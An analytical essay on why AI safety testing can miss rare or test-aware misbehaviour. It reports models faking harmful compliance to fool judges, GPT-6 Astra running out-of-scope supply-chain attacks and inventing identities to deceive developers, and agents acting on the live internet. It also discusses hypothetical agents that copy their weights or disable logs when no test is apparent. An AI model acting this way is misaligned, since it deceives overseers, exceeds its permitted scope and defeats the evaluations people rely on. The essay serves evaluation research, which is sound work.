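In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues studied answers that look harmful but are not. A model asked for a poison recipe can refuse, comply, or write a confident-sounding recipe that doesn't work. In one example, the open model QwQ-32B explained how to synthesise "Neuroxin-9" and "Cyanide-12", neither of which exists.

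They first asked which of these options models prefer. They gave more than 80 models a set of plainly harmful requests and explained the three options, with examples and an argument for each. Each model reasoned about the choice, named its option and then wrote its answer. Many models chose the fake over a refusal, though GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. The researchers tested whether training method, step-by-step reasoning or a general tendency to lie explained this choice, and found no significant effect. The experiment measures what models choose when they are offered the fake, so the rate of unprompted faking could be quite different.

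Panfilov and colleagues then instructed each model to write fakes, discarded the refusals and gave the remaining answers to eight automatic judges that other researchers use to detect harmful output. The fakes fooled the judges, including two designed to separate willingness to help from accuracy. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. LlamaGuard did best, but it is known to miss a great deal of real harm, and the researchers think this explains its result.

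To verify that the wrong answers were deliberate, the researchers needed questions with known answers. They reworded school mathematics problems on harmless and harmful themes, kept those that a model could solve in the harmless version, and told the model to answer the harmful version dishonestly. They then tested whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, could separate the deliberate errors from the correct answers. They had trained the probe on cases where the model stated the same fact honestly and dishonestly. On three models with 32 billion parameters, the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of deceptions it catches with the share of the answers it flags that are deceptive, was between 73% and 96%. On the two smallest models it was 8% and 27%.

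The probe also flagged over 99% of the fake harmful answers from the three larger models, and fewer than 5% of their answers to ordinary requests. But the fakes were about dangerous topics and the ordinary answers were not, so the probe might partly have detected the topic. The mathematics test is better evidence, since both the honest and the dishonest answers had harmful themes. Pushing QwQ-32B's activations along the direction the probe had learned could lower its rate of deliberate errors on those problems to 5% or raise it to 96%.

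These scoring errors tend to overcount harm. If a judge flags every harmful answer and some fakes, an upper bound on flagged answers is still an upper bound on harmful ones, though a pessimistic one. But comparing two models by their flagged rates could rank a model that often fakes compliance as more dangerous than one that really complies, but less often.

The error reverses direction when the feared behaviour is deliberately bad work. Suppose X is handing in a security review that omits a flaw the agent has noticed. A judge that cannot tell a sabotaged recipe from a working one may well fail to tell a sabotaged review from a careful one, and each time it fails, it misses a violation. This inference extends the finding from chemistry to code, which testers can at least run.

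Before the test begins, a developer can check the scoring rule by writing sample runs in which an agent does X in various ways, mixing them with ordinary runs, and counting how many of the samples the rule catches. If it catches all of 300 independently written samples, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. The bound covers only the ways of doing X that the developer thought of.

### Stability

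The coding agent began each of its 3,000 test tasks with an empty memory. In use, it keeps notes from one task to the next, and after a month the notes include an engineer's remark that the log slows things down. The agent now switches off the log in every tenth task. The certified 0.1% still holds for the agent with an empty memory, but not for the agent in use.

A change of prompt can have as large an effect. Panfilov and colleagues ran an automated attack with 50 harmful requests on Qwen3-32B twice, using the same weights but different prompts. Under a standard safety prompt, the model either refused or, as far as the probe could tell, complied honestly. Under a prompt that told it to fake compliance, it never refused, and the probe classified 96% of its harmful-looking answers as deceptive.

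A developer also can't rely on a certificate issued for a related model. In the same study, Grok 3 was honest about refusing, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 tended to fake. A company that replaces its agent with a smaller model from the same family therefore needs to test the replacement separately.

Some changes are easy to overlook because the model's name stays the same. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous data from the training of protein models was an effective safeguard, but would not necessarily remain so after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). The models had open weights, so anyone who downloaded one could try to fine-tune it. AISI also found that raising the cap on computation per task changes measured capability, so a bound obtained under a low cap doesn't carry over to a user with a high one.

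The released model may also differ from the tested one. In December 2026, AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had used a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. If so, the change is for the better, but that conclusion rests on evidence about the safeguards, not on AISI's tests.

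Stability is the easiest premise to check for a company that runs its own model. The company can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights file and compare it, along with the prompts, tools, sampling settings and computing budget, with the testers' record. A customer who reaches the model through another company's servers has to trust the provider for most of this. If anything has changed, the developer must either argue that the change cannot affect X or test again, and another bound of 0.1% requires another 3,000 clean tasks.

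Memory needs different treatment because it changes with every task. The testers can start each test run with a memory drawn at random from agents already in use. Memory then becomes part of the input distribution, and the certificate covers it to the extent that the sample is typical.

### Dispositions that disappear under test

The step-by-step argument ends in a conditional, but most philosophers have given up the idea that a disposition is simply a conditional. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* describes rejecting this idea as the standard view. In one counterexample, from C. B. Martin, a device makes a live wire go dead at the moment of contact, which removes the disposition. In another, from Mark Johnston, a glass is wrapped in protective packing, which blocks the disposition's effect without removing the disposition.

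In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis describes a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. He has done nothing to it, but he is resolved to cast a spell that makes it sturdy the instant anything strikes it. The glass would therefore not break if struck. Yet it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line, and Lewis held that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so it is fragile too. Similarly, a coding agent can be disposed to issue forbidden commands even if a monitor blocks them. A thief who copies the agent's weights would get that disposition without the monitor.

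On Lewis's own account, a disposition has a basis in the object. Roughly, a thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if it has some intrinsic property that, if kept long enough, would combine with C to cause M. For an AI model, the basis would be something in the weights, which a clean record of behaviour does not reveal.

When a model behaves well because it has noticed a test, the protection against bad behavior is inside the model. Philosophers disagree about whether an object with this kind of internal protection still has the disposition. Choi argues that a glass isn't fragile if a built-in property would stop it from breaking, and several others reject this. A developer doesn't need to settle the dispute. It wants to know whether the agent would copy its weights, whichever theory of dispositions is right, and it can include the protection in C. "With the monitor running", "with the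 monitor off" and "with no sign of a test" give three separate conditionals, and both sides can agree on what would make each one true.

Lewis also answered the objection that the effect would still show because no device could remove a disposition instantly. He replied that breaking or electrocution takes time, so a fast circuit breaker can interrupt it partway. But by then the process has already started. Testers who count only completed thefts of weights will miss every attempt that a safeguard cut short, which is why X in the example includes starting to copy.

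### Showing presence and showing absence

On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people build into their own. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The targets were outside the scope of the security test. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

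A single completed attack refutes the claim that GPT-6 Astra would never do this in such a simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 6.3% refutes the same claim about that model. The claim is still open for GPT-5.5, which made no attacks. Suppose AISI ran each model 48 times, which would fit both percentages if GPT-6 Astra attacked 14 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 3 times. With no attacks in 48 runs, the 95% upper bound on GPT-5.5's attack rate would be about 6%, so it might attack nearly as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

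Evidence that a disposition is present also needs fewer premises than evidence that it is absent. Reach and full effort are established, since the test evidently contained a trigger situation and the model did the thing. The scoring premise remains, because the testers must have classified the event correctly. Any claim about the model in use needs constancy and stability as well. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, meaning that the model may have behaved differently after noticing that the environment was artificial. AISI had also tested a pre-release version with the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, switched off. It concluded that the model could *possibly* attempt the same outside a simulation.

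Philosophers also have a counterexample to inferring that a disposition is present from the behaviour it would produce. A foam dish makes a distinctive noise when struck, and a man who hates foam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks when struck, but it isn't fragile. Something similar may have happened in the simulation. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Perhaps the runs revealed a readiness to treat vague replies as consent rather than a disposition to attack without consent.

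Two details count against this innocent reading. The model sometimes took the reply as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It also still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. But a model that asks its overseers for permission is not hiding its plan from them. The runs are good evidence of a disposition to attack targets outside the scope, at least in simulation, but weaker evidence of scheming.

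Another AISI investigation covered 122 runs of one cyber challenge with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations rather than simulated targets. Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers off. The 10 runs were enough to establish that such behaviour occurs, whereas 122 clean runs would only have put an upper bound of about 2.4% on its rate.

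The same holds for capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break into AISI's simulated company network, but that doesn't show that it would fail with more computation or better tools. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI as saying that the models' abilities probably exceed what it has reported.

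Even a success has to be reported with its circumstances. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) mentions that a misconfigured router let the model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, and that no human defenders were present. A model may also succeed by remembering a problem from its training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's test of writing attacks for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities because it was concerned that the model might have seen the original problems in training, which is known as contamination.

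### Whether a rate could be enough

Some readers will think that the five premises make dispositions needlessly mysterious. According to Stephen Mumford's entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1998), to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. If scheming, too, is only a pattern of behaviour, then we can find out about it by sampling that behaviour, and a certificate over a sufficiently rich distribution is enough.

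Manley and Wasserman's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, makes this precise. A thing is disposed to do M in C if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where each case is a complete scenario that settles everything causally relevant. The packed glass is fragile because it would break in enough of the possible cases of being struck, most of which involve no packing. The theory also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. It defines dispositions in terms of a proportion of cases, which is also what a certificate bounds.

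A defender of this view can answer each of the failures above. If the stock contains too few trigger situations, the testers should add more. If a monitor hides the behaviour, they should test with and without the monitor. The view is right for many claims. To claim that the agent rarely deletes unrelated files on tasks like those in the stock, the company needs the certificate, scoring and stability, but not a theory of the agent's goals.

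The problem with this view is that every case the testers can draw is a test. If signs of a test affect what the model does, they are causally relevant, and the full range of cases includes some without them. A richer collection of tests doesn't supply those cases unless the model can't tell tests from real use or acts the same in both, which is the constancy premise. The company could instead sample from real use by having people review a random share of the agent's daily work. That would help with frequent and visible violations, but for the theft of the weights, the company would have to wait for the event it wants to prevent.

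Another difficulty is how to weight different cases. There are infinitely many possible scenarios, and critics of Manley and Wasserman point out that nobody has a satisfactory way to compare the sizes of such collections. For a certificate, the testers choose the weights, and their choice can decide the result. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags of severity three or higher, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks were independent, the exact method for counting failures gives GPT-6 Astra a 95% upper bound of about 0.08%, lower than the coding agent's 0.1%. But in AISI's simulation, the same model completed an attack in 29.2% of runs.

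The models even rank differently depending on the source of the tasks. OpenAI concluded from its alignment evaluations that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, whereas AISI saw Astra complete attacks more than four times as often as Sol. The tests also differed in what they counted and in which safeguards were running, so the mix of tasks may not explain the whole difference. Both results can still be correct. Most people would have considered 54,218 tasks a rich distribution before AISI published its own.

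Manley and Wasserman's theory also leaves open what proportion of trigger situations is suitable. For fragility, it may be large. But most companies would want to know about a model that would steal its own weights in one trigger situation out of a thousand. A certified rate of 0.1% would not rule out such a model, even if every test task were a trigger situation.

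## Checking whether testing reached the rare situations that matter

The argument for the coding agent assumed that a tenth of the testers' tasks were trigger situations. That is a high estimate, since few internal coding jobs would give an agent the password to the server that stores its own weights. When the share is smaller, the certified 0.1% limits the agent's behavior in those situations much less.

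### From the overall rate to the rate in trigger situations

Let e be the share of test tasks that are trigger situations, r the agent's violation rate in those tasks, and s its rate in all other tasks. The overall rate p is a weighted average:

p = e · r + (1 − e) · s.

The second term cannot be negative, so e · r is at most p. If the certificate bounds p at u, then

r ≤ u/e.

The true r equals p/e when every violation happens in a trigger situation. This is true of a scheming agent that behaves well the rest of the time, so a developer cannot dismiss the formula as too pessimistic. The table shows the bound on r that the agent's certificate gives for different values of e, and how many clean tasks the testers would need for a bound of 1%.

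| Share of trigger situations (e) | Bound on r when u = 0.1% | Clean random tasks needed to bound r at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | none | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | none | 3 million |

The bound disappears when one in 1,000 tasks contains a trigger situation, because 3,000 random tasks then have a 5% chance of including none. An agent that copied its weights at every opportunity would therefore pass the test 5% of the time, which is the risk of error that 95% confidence permits. At one in 10,000, the chance of including no trigger situation rises to 74%.

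Sorting the tasks after the test hardly helps. If one task in 100 is a trigger situation, the 3,000 tasks include about 30 of them, and 30 clean runs give an upper bound of 9.5% instead of 10%.

Combinations of ordinary task features can produce values of e this small. Suppose an agent misbehaves only when three features coincide, for instance a certain kind of file, an absent reviewer and a deadline. If each occurs independently in one task out of 20, all three occur together in one out of 8,000. A fourth such feature makes it one in 160,000.

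### The price of a bound on rare situations

To bound r at 1% when e is one in 10,000, the testers need an overall bound of one in a million, which requires about three million clean tasks. Roughly 300 of those would be trigger situations, and the rest would provide no information about r. If the testers could draw trigger situations directly, 300 clean tasks would give the same bound.

This is very efficient for a trigger that someone has thought of. The company could divide its original 3,000 tasks among ten kinds of trigger situation, 300 for each, and bound the violation rate in each kind at 1%. If it wanted 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold at once, it would need about 530 tasks for each kind. But it can only do this for situations it can describe in advance, and the ones it builds must resemble those the agent will meet in use.

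Testers who cannot describe the triggers can at least test each kind of situation in proportion to how often it will occur in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a way of doing this at OpenAI. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, keep the opening part of each conversation and have the new model write the next response. They then use the share of bad responses to estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these estimates were substantially better than the baselines.

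A realistic mixture of prompts is right for testing common faults, but trigger situations are then as rare in the test as they are in use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that OpenAI's deployment simulation loses resolution for sufficiently rare events. Automated red-teaming, which searches for prompts that make a model fail, finds extreme failures but doesn't give the probability that they will occur, because it changes the mixture of prompts. OpenAI uses the simulation alongside red-teaming and targeted tests, according to its post *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

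The gap is more serious when an agent is used at scale. If it handles a million tasks a day, a violation rate of 0.1% permits 1,000 violations a day. If one task in 10,000 is a trigger situation, the agent meets 100 a day, although its 3,000 test tasks probably included none. Even a certified rate of one in a million permits an average of one violation a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

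### What aircraft engineers learned about very low failure rates

Safety engineers faced this problem decades ago with flight-control software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a requirement that critical aircraft electronics fail at most once in a billion hours. They consider it reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They ask whether anyone can demonstrate that a system meets this requirement.

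Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an assessor had no opinion about its failure rate beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini show that the probability of a further t hours without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 clean hours has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it would need a billion clean hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. If we count tasks instead of hours, an agent that completed 3,000 test tasks without a violation would have about a 0.3% chance of completing its first million tasks without one.

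An assessor who already has good reason to trust the program can conclude more, but that reason must come from evidence other than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000, must essentially believe this before the test begins. A developer's past successes give only limited grounds for trust. If a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful projects this is 92%, and Littlewood and Strigini consider even that optimistic because a new product may differ from the old ones.

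Testing many copies at once doesn't solve the problem for aircraft either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also extrapolated from the rate at which programmers find and remove bugs. For one program, the trend implied that 23 bugs had to be removed and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

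Their calculations allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 32 years for a system that receives one input per hour and 16 days for one that receives one per month. This doesn't help with a flight-control system, which receives ten or more inputs per second. A coding agent is more promising, because a company can run thousands of copies in parallel on simulated tasks and may be able to afford three million tasks.

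The company would then be limited by how far it could trust the grading of its tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument about twenty years later. They found that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and that it had become more important to be able to trust the test equipment and whatever decides whether an output is correct. For the coding agent, a second model would have to grade the three million runs. If people checked that model's grading on a random 3,000 of them, they would expect to see 0.3 trigger situations, so they would learn almost nothing about how well it grades the situations that matter most.

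The lowest failure probability that anyone can establish depends on the system and the available evidence. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the reading, common among those who cite them, that this limit is a fixed figure such as one in 10,000. Their 1993 paper does give a reason to expect low failure probabilities to be harder to establish for software than for other engineered systems. Software failures come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events". An engineer can overload a bridge to measure its reserve strength, but there may be no equivalent load that brings a program steadily closer to failing.

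### Estimating rare responses by importance sampling

A violation may be rare even in a common situation, because the model only occasionally picks the bad response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any text meant to defeat the safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one greedy response to each. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 1.6% and 63.9%.

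The 74.0% is a share of requests, and for many of them the chance of a harmful response on a single try was very small. The figure also depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for about 63% of requests that produced no harmful responses. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge, a fine-tuned language model, can be wrong.

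Sampling 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so the paper uses importance sampling, which draws responses from a less safe version of the model and then corrects for the difference between the two models.

1. They find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it, which makes the model refuse less often.
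2. They keep this unsafe version close to the original by blending the two models' word probabilities and by letting the original take over after the first few words. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests.
3. They sample responses from the unsafe version, and the judge marks the harmful ones.
4. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

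The estimate for a request is the average over all k sampled responses,

(1/k) · Σ h(x) · P(x)/Q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, P is the original model's probability and Q the unsafe version's. Suppose 50 of 500 responses are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less probable under the original. The estimate is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. If the researchers had sampled the original model 500 times, they would have seen no harmful response 95% of the time.

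The estimates generally agreed with the results of sampling 10,000 responses directly, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Direct sampling could not verify the study's smallest estimates, such as one of five in a trillion.

Importance sampling also gives an estimate rather than an upper bound. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original does, 500 samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. This could easily happen with the coding agent, since a version that answers more forbidden questions may be no more likely to copy its weights. The method also needs access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a second model by sampling only from the original and directing more of the sampling to partly written responses that look likely to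 end in harm.

Both methods start from a request that someone has chosen, and small changes in its wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Testers who tried only the original would have had an accurate estimate for that wording, but it would not have predicted how the model responds to people who phrase the request differently.

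To say something about unseen requests, Angell and colleagues assume that they come independently from the same distribution as the tested ones. Let F(τ) be the share of tested requests whose harm probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is then

1 − F(τ)^n.

They randomly split the 7,725 reworded requests, used 30% to estimate F, and reliably predicted the risk on the remaining 70%. But if they split the requests individually, as their description suggests, nearly every "unseen" request was a rewording of one they had already tested. The formula also can't predict results worse than the worst one tested. If no tested request exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero, however large n is.

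### Forecasting from the worst test queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond the worst case they have seen. For each query in a test set they measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a response shows the behaviour in question. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it until the share is 1/n. The score at that point is their forecast for the worst of n queries.

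Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% begins at an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴. Going from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by two thirds. If the line holds, each further factor of ten does the same, so the probability would be about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. The developer could then forecast a 1.7% risk from a test in which nearly every query had a probability of at most 0.01%.

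Jones and colleagues tried this on models from Anthropic, with queries seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, although the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. It was too low, the dangerous direction, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted one curve to all the scores was too low in 72% of cases.

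Another of their experiments is closer to the coding agent. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role. Under these prompts, the same model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own weights elsewhere. For individual questions, the forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 for questions where no prompt in the test set had pushed that probability above one half, and these are the cases where a developer needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

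Their method makes stronger assumptions than the general theorem it uses. Test queries and later queries must come from the same distribution, and the ten worst test queries must already lie on the straight part of the curve. The researchers did not study distribution changes or attackers who adapt to the model. They also checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in queries, so a company that tests 1,000 tasks and runs a million a day would reach the edge of that range on its first day.

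### Triggers that nobody sampled

Suppose one coding agent never copies its weights. A second agent behaves exactly like the first, except that it always copies its weights when a task contains a particular combination of features, which occurs in one task out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 random tasks has a 99% chance of missing this combination. If the test misses it, the two agents have the same probability of giving any particular response to each test task.

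Importance sampling will then give the same estimates for both, apart from chance. The unsafe version of the second agent might start copying its weights even without the combination. But the fourth step would multiply each such response by its tiny probability under the original agent in that task, so the estimate would be near zero. That estimate would be correct for the task the testers chose, and sampling more responses to the same task would only make it more precise.

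Extreme-value forecasting can't distinguish the two agents either, because their ten highest scores are the same and so give the same fitted line. Yet the second agent has a 63% chance of meeting its trigger in the next 100,000 tasks. A test set large enough to include the trigger would produce a sudden jump at the top of the curve, but by then the testers would have seen the agent copy its weights and would not need a forecast.

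Testers might be able to search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear. Eshra and colleagues use a similar approach for a different kind of failure, extremely long or repetitive output. They generate random prompts, keep those with the worst results, produce variations on them and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, prompts that survive four rounds represent about one in 10,000 of the original distribution. The researchers report that as few as 200 evaluations were enough to produce severe cases and estimate their probability.

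The search works because output length varies by degree, so a prompt that makes the output somewhat longer can help find one that makes it much longer. This doesn't work for a trigger that requires four features at once, because a task with three of them produces the same good behaviour as a task with none. Eshra and colleagues also warn that their probabilities apply to the artificial prompts they generate and are not estimates of how often a failure will happen in use.

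The original certificate provides some protection against unknown triggers. If the test tasks match those in use, violations from all causes combined, including triggers nobody has imagined, occur in at most 0.1% of tasks. That may be good enough for misplaced files, but it is much less reassuring for stolen weights. The limit also depends on triggers staying as rare as they were in the test. An attacker who learns the combination can put it into every task, and the second agent will then copy its weights every time.

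## Checking whether the model behaves the same when it is tested

The triggers discussed so far are rare in tests because they are rare everywhere, but a trigger can also be rare in tests because it requires that a task not look like a test. Suppose the coding agent copies its weights only when a task shows no sign of being artificial, and every task the testers build has some sign, such as a server name that no real company would use or a clock set to the wrong year. The agent will not copy its weights in any of the 3,000 runs, and running three million such tasks would not reveal the behavior either.

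A random sample can misrepresent the stock of tasks by chance, but this error usually shrinks as the sample grows, because drawing a task doesn't change how the agent would handle it. If the agent reacts to signs of a test, however, testing changes the behaviour that the testers want to measure. A larger sample then measures behaviour under test more precisely without improving the estimate of behaviour in use. Constancy is the premise that behaviour under test and behaviour in use don't differ, or differ too little to matter.

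A model can behave differently when it is tested even if it has no secret plan. An instruction such as "complete the following evaluation task safely" might make any agent more careful than a hurried request from an engineer would.

### Two models with identical test results

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values would produce different distributions of data. If two values produce the same distribution, we can't distinguish them, however much data we collect. Here the quantity is the kind of model the company has. A steady model never copies its weights, while a conditional model behaves like a steady one when there is any sign of a test and copies its weights when there is none.

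Three assumptions make these models impossible to tell apart by testing:

1. The testers observe a finite set of situations, which is only part of what the agent could meet.
2. The agent's behaviour can depend on something it observes that is correlated with testing.
3. The steady and conditional models behave alike in every situation the testers produce, and differently in some others.

The proof compares the probability of a test transcript under the two models. A transcript is a series of observations and actions, and its probability is the product of the environment's probability for each observation and the model's probability for each action. Both models face the same test environment, and by the third assumption they have the same action probabilities. Every transcript therefore has the same probability under both models, and so does every collection of transcripts. The likelihood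 ratio is 1, so any rule that picks between the models from test results does no better than guessing.

A clean record is still evidence against every model that would have misbehaved in the tests, and it still supports the certificate, so the result does not imply that testing is useless. Nor does it imply that a well-behaved model is deceptive. The result does not apply if the model is too simple to represent the difference between tests and use, but this second assumption is a weak one for a large language model. The model does not have to recognize that it is being tested, since any correlation between testing and, say, the format of the prompt is enough.

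As with any change of distribution, the agent's violation rate can be higher in real use than in tests by at most t, the share of probability by which what it sees in the two settings differs. If someone received equal numbers of test and real tasks in random order and sorted them as well as possible, they would be right (1 + t)/2 of the time. If the best possible sorter is right 55% of the time, t is 10%, so a violation rate certified to be at most 0.1% in tests is guaranteed only to be at most 10.1% in use. A guarantee of at most 0.2% would require the best possible sorter to be right at most 50.05% of the time. Measuring one sorter's accuracy that finely would take nearly four million tasks, and it wouldn't rule out a better sorter.

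### How wrong an estimate from testing can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how large an error this problem can force on testers. Let e be the share of test tasks that contain the trigger, f the share in use, n the number of random tests, and L the difference in average loss between trigger tasks and others. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that differs from it only on trigger tasks. Whatever method the testers use to estimate the loss in use, for at least one of the two models its expected error is at least

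(f · L/4) · (1 − e)^n.

The last factor is the chance that the tests include no trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in one in 100,000 test tasks and in 10% of tasks in use. Suppose also that the unsafe agent violates the rules in every task with the trigger and in no others, so L is 1. With 3,000 tests, the last factor is 97% and the expected error is at least about 2.4 percentage points.

The reason is that the safe agent's violation rate in use is zero and the unsafe agent's is 10%, but 97% of the time the testers would see the same clean results from either. When that happens, they have to give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 5% is off by five points for either agent, and any other estimate is further off for one of them. A direct calculation for this pair puts the smallest achievable worst-case error at about 4.9 points, so Srivastava's figure is conservative.

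The certificate's upper bound of 0.1% is correct, because the unsafe agent's true violation rate on test tasks is 0.001%. But if a company had the unsafe agent and read 0.1% as the violation rate in use, it would underestimate that rate by 9.9 percentage points.

About 300,000 random tests would have a 95% chance of including the trigger. Running more tests helps only if e is above zero. If the trigger is the absence of any sign of a test, e may be exactly zero, in which case the bound is 2.5 points however many tests are run.

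Testers don't have to sample at random, and can choose each test in light of earlier results. To study this, Srivastava places the trigger in such a way that every task the testers might choose has the same chance e of containing it. However cleverly they search, the chance that n tests find it is then at most n · e, or 3% in the worked case. The lower bound on the expected error becomes

(e · L/4) · (1 − n · e),

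which is only about 0.00024 percentage points, ten thousand times smaller than before. The figure is tiny because this way of placing the trigger makes it as rare in use, on average, as in tests, so the safe and unsafe agents hardly differ. The theorem therefore shows that clever searching may not help to find a well-hidden trigger, but not that it would leave an error of 2.4 points. For a large gap between tests and use, Srivastava turns to cryptography. Under standard but unproven assumptions, someone with a secret key could produce the trigger in every task, while no feasible search without the key would find it.

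Srivastava also considers testers who can look inside the model with a probe that detects whether a task has set off the trigger. The number of tasks they need no longer depends on how rare the trigger is in tests. According to the paper, it is enough to have

18/(g² · r²) · ln(12/h)

tasks from testing and the same number from real use. Here r is the error they will tolerate, h is the permitted chance of exceeding it, and g measures the probe's quality. It is the share of trigger tasks the probe flags, plus the share of other tasks it correctly passes, minus 1. If both shares are 90%, an error of one percentage point with 95% confidence requires about 1.5 million tasks from each source.

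The true requirement could be higher, because the proof treats the flagged tasks and the passed tasks as if each group contained the whole sample. The formula also assumes that the testers have tasks from real use. If they could score the agent's work on those tasks directly, they could get the same precision by counting violations on about 18,000 tasks.

### Predicting an agent from its goals

Srivastava's theorems allow the model to do anything on trigger tasks. An agent that competently pursues a known goal is more predictable, because its past choices reveal something about what it believes will work. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive exactly how much those choices reveal. They assume that the agent acts as if it had an internal model of cause and effect and chose whatever has the highest expected utility under that model. They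 also assume that observers know this utility, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions were correct in the environment where it was observed. They ask which decisions the observers can rule out in a new environment.

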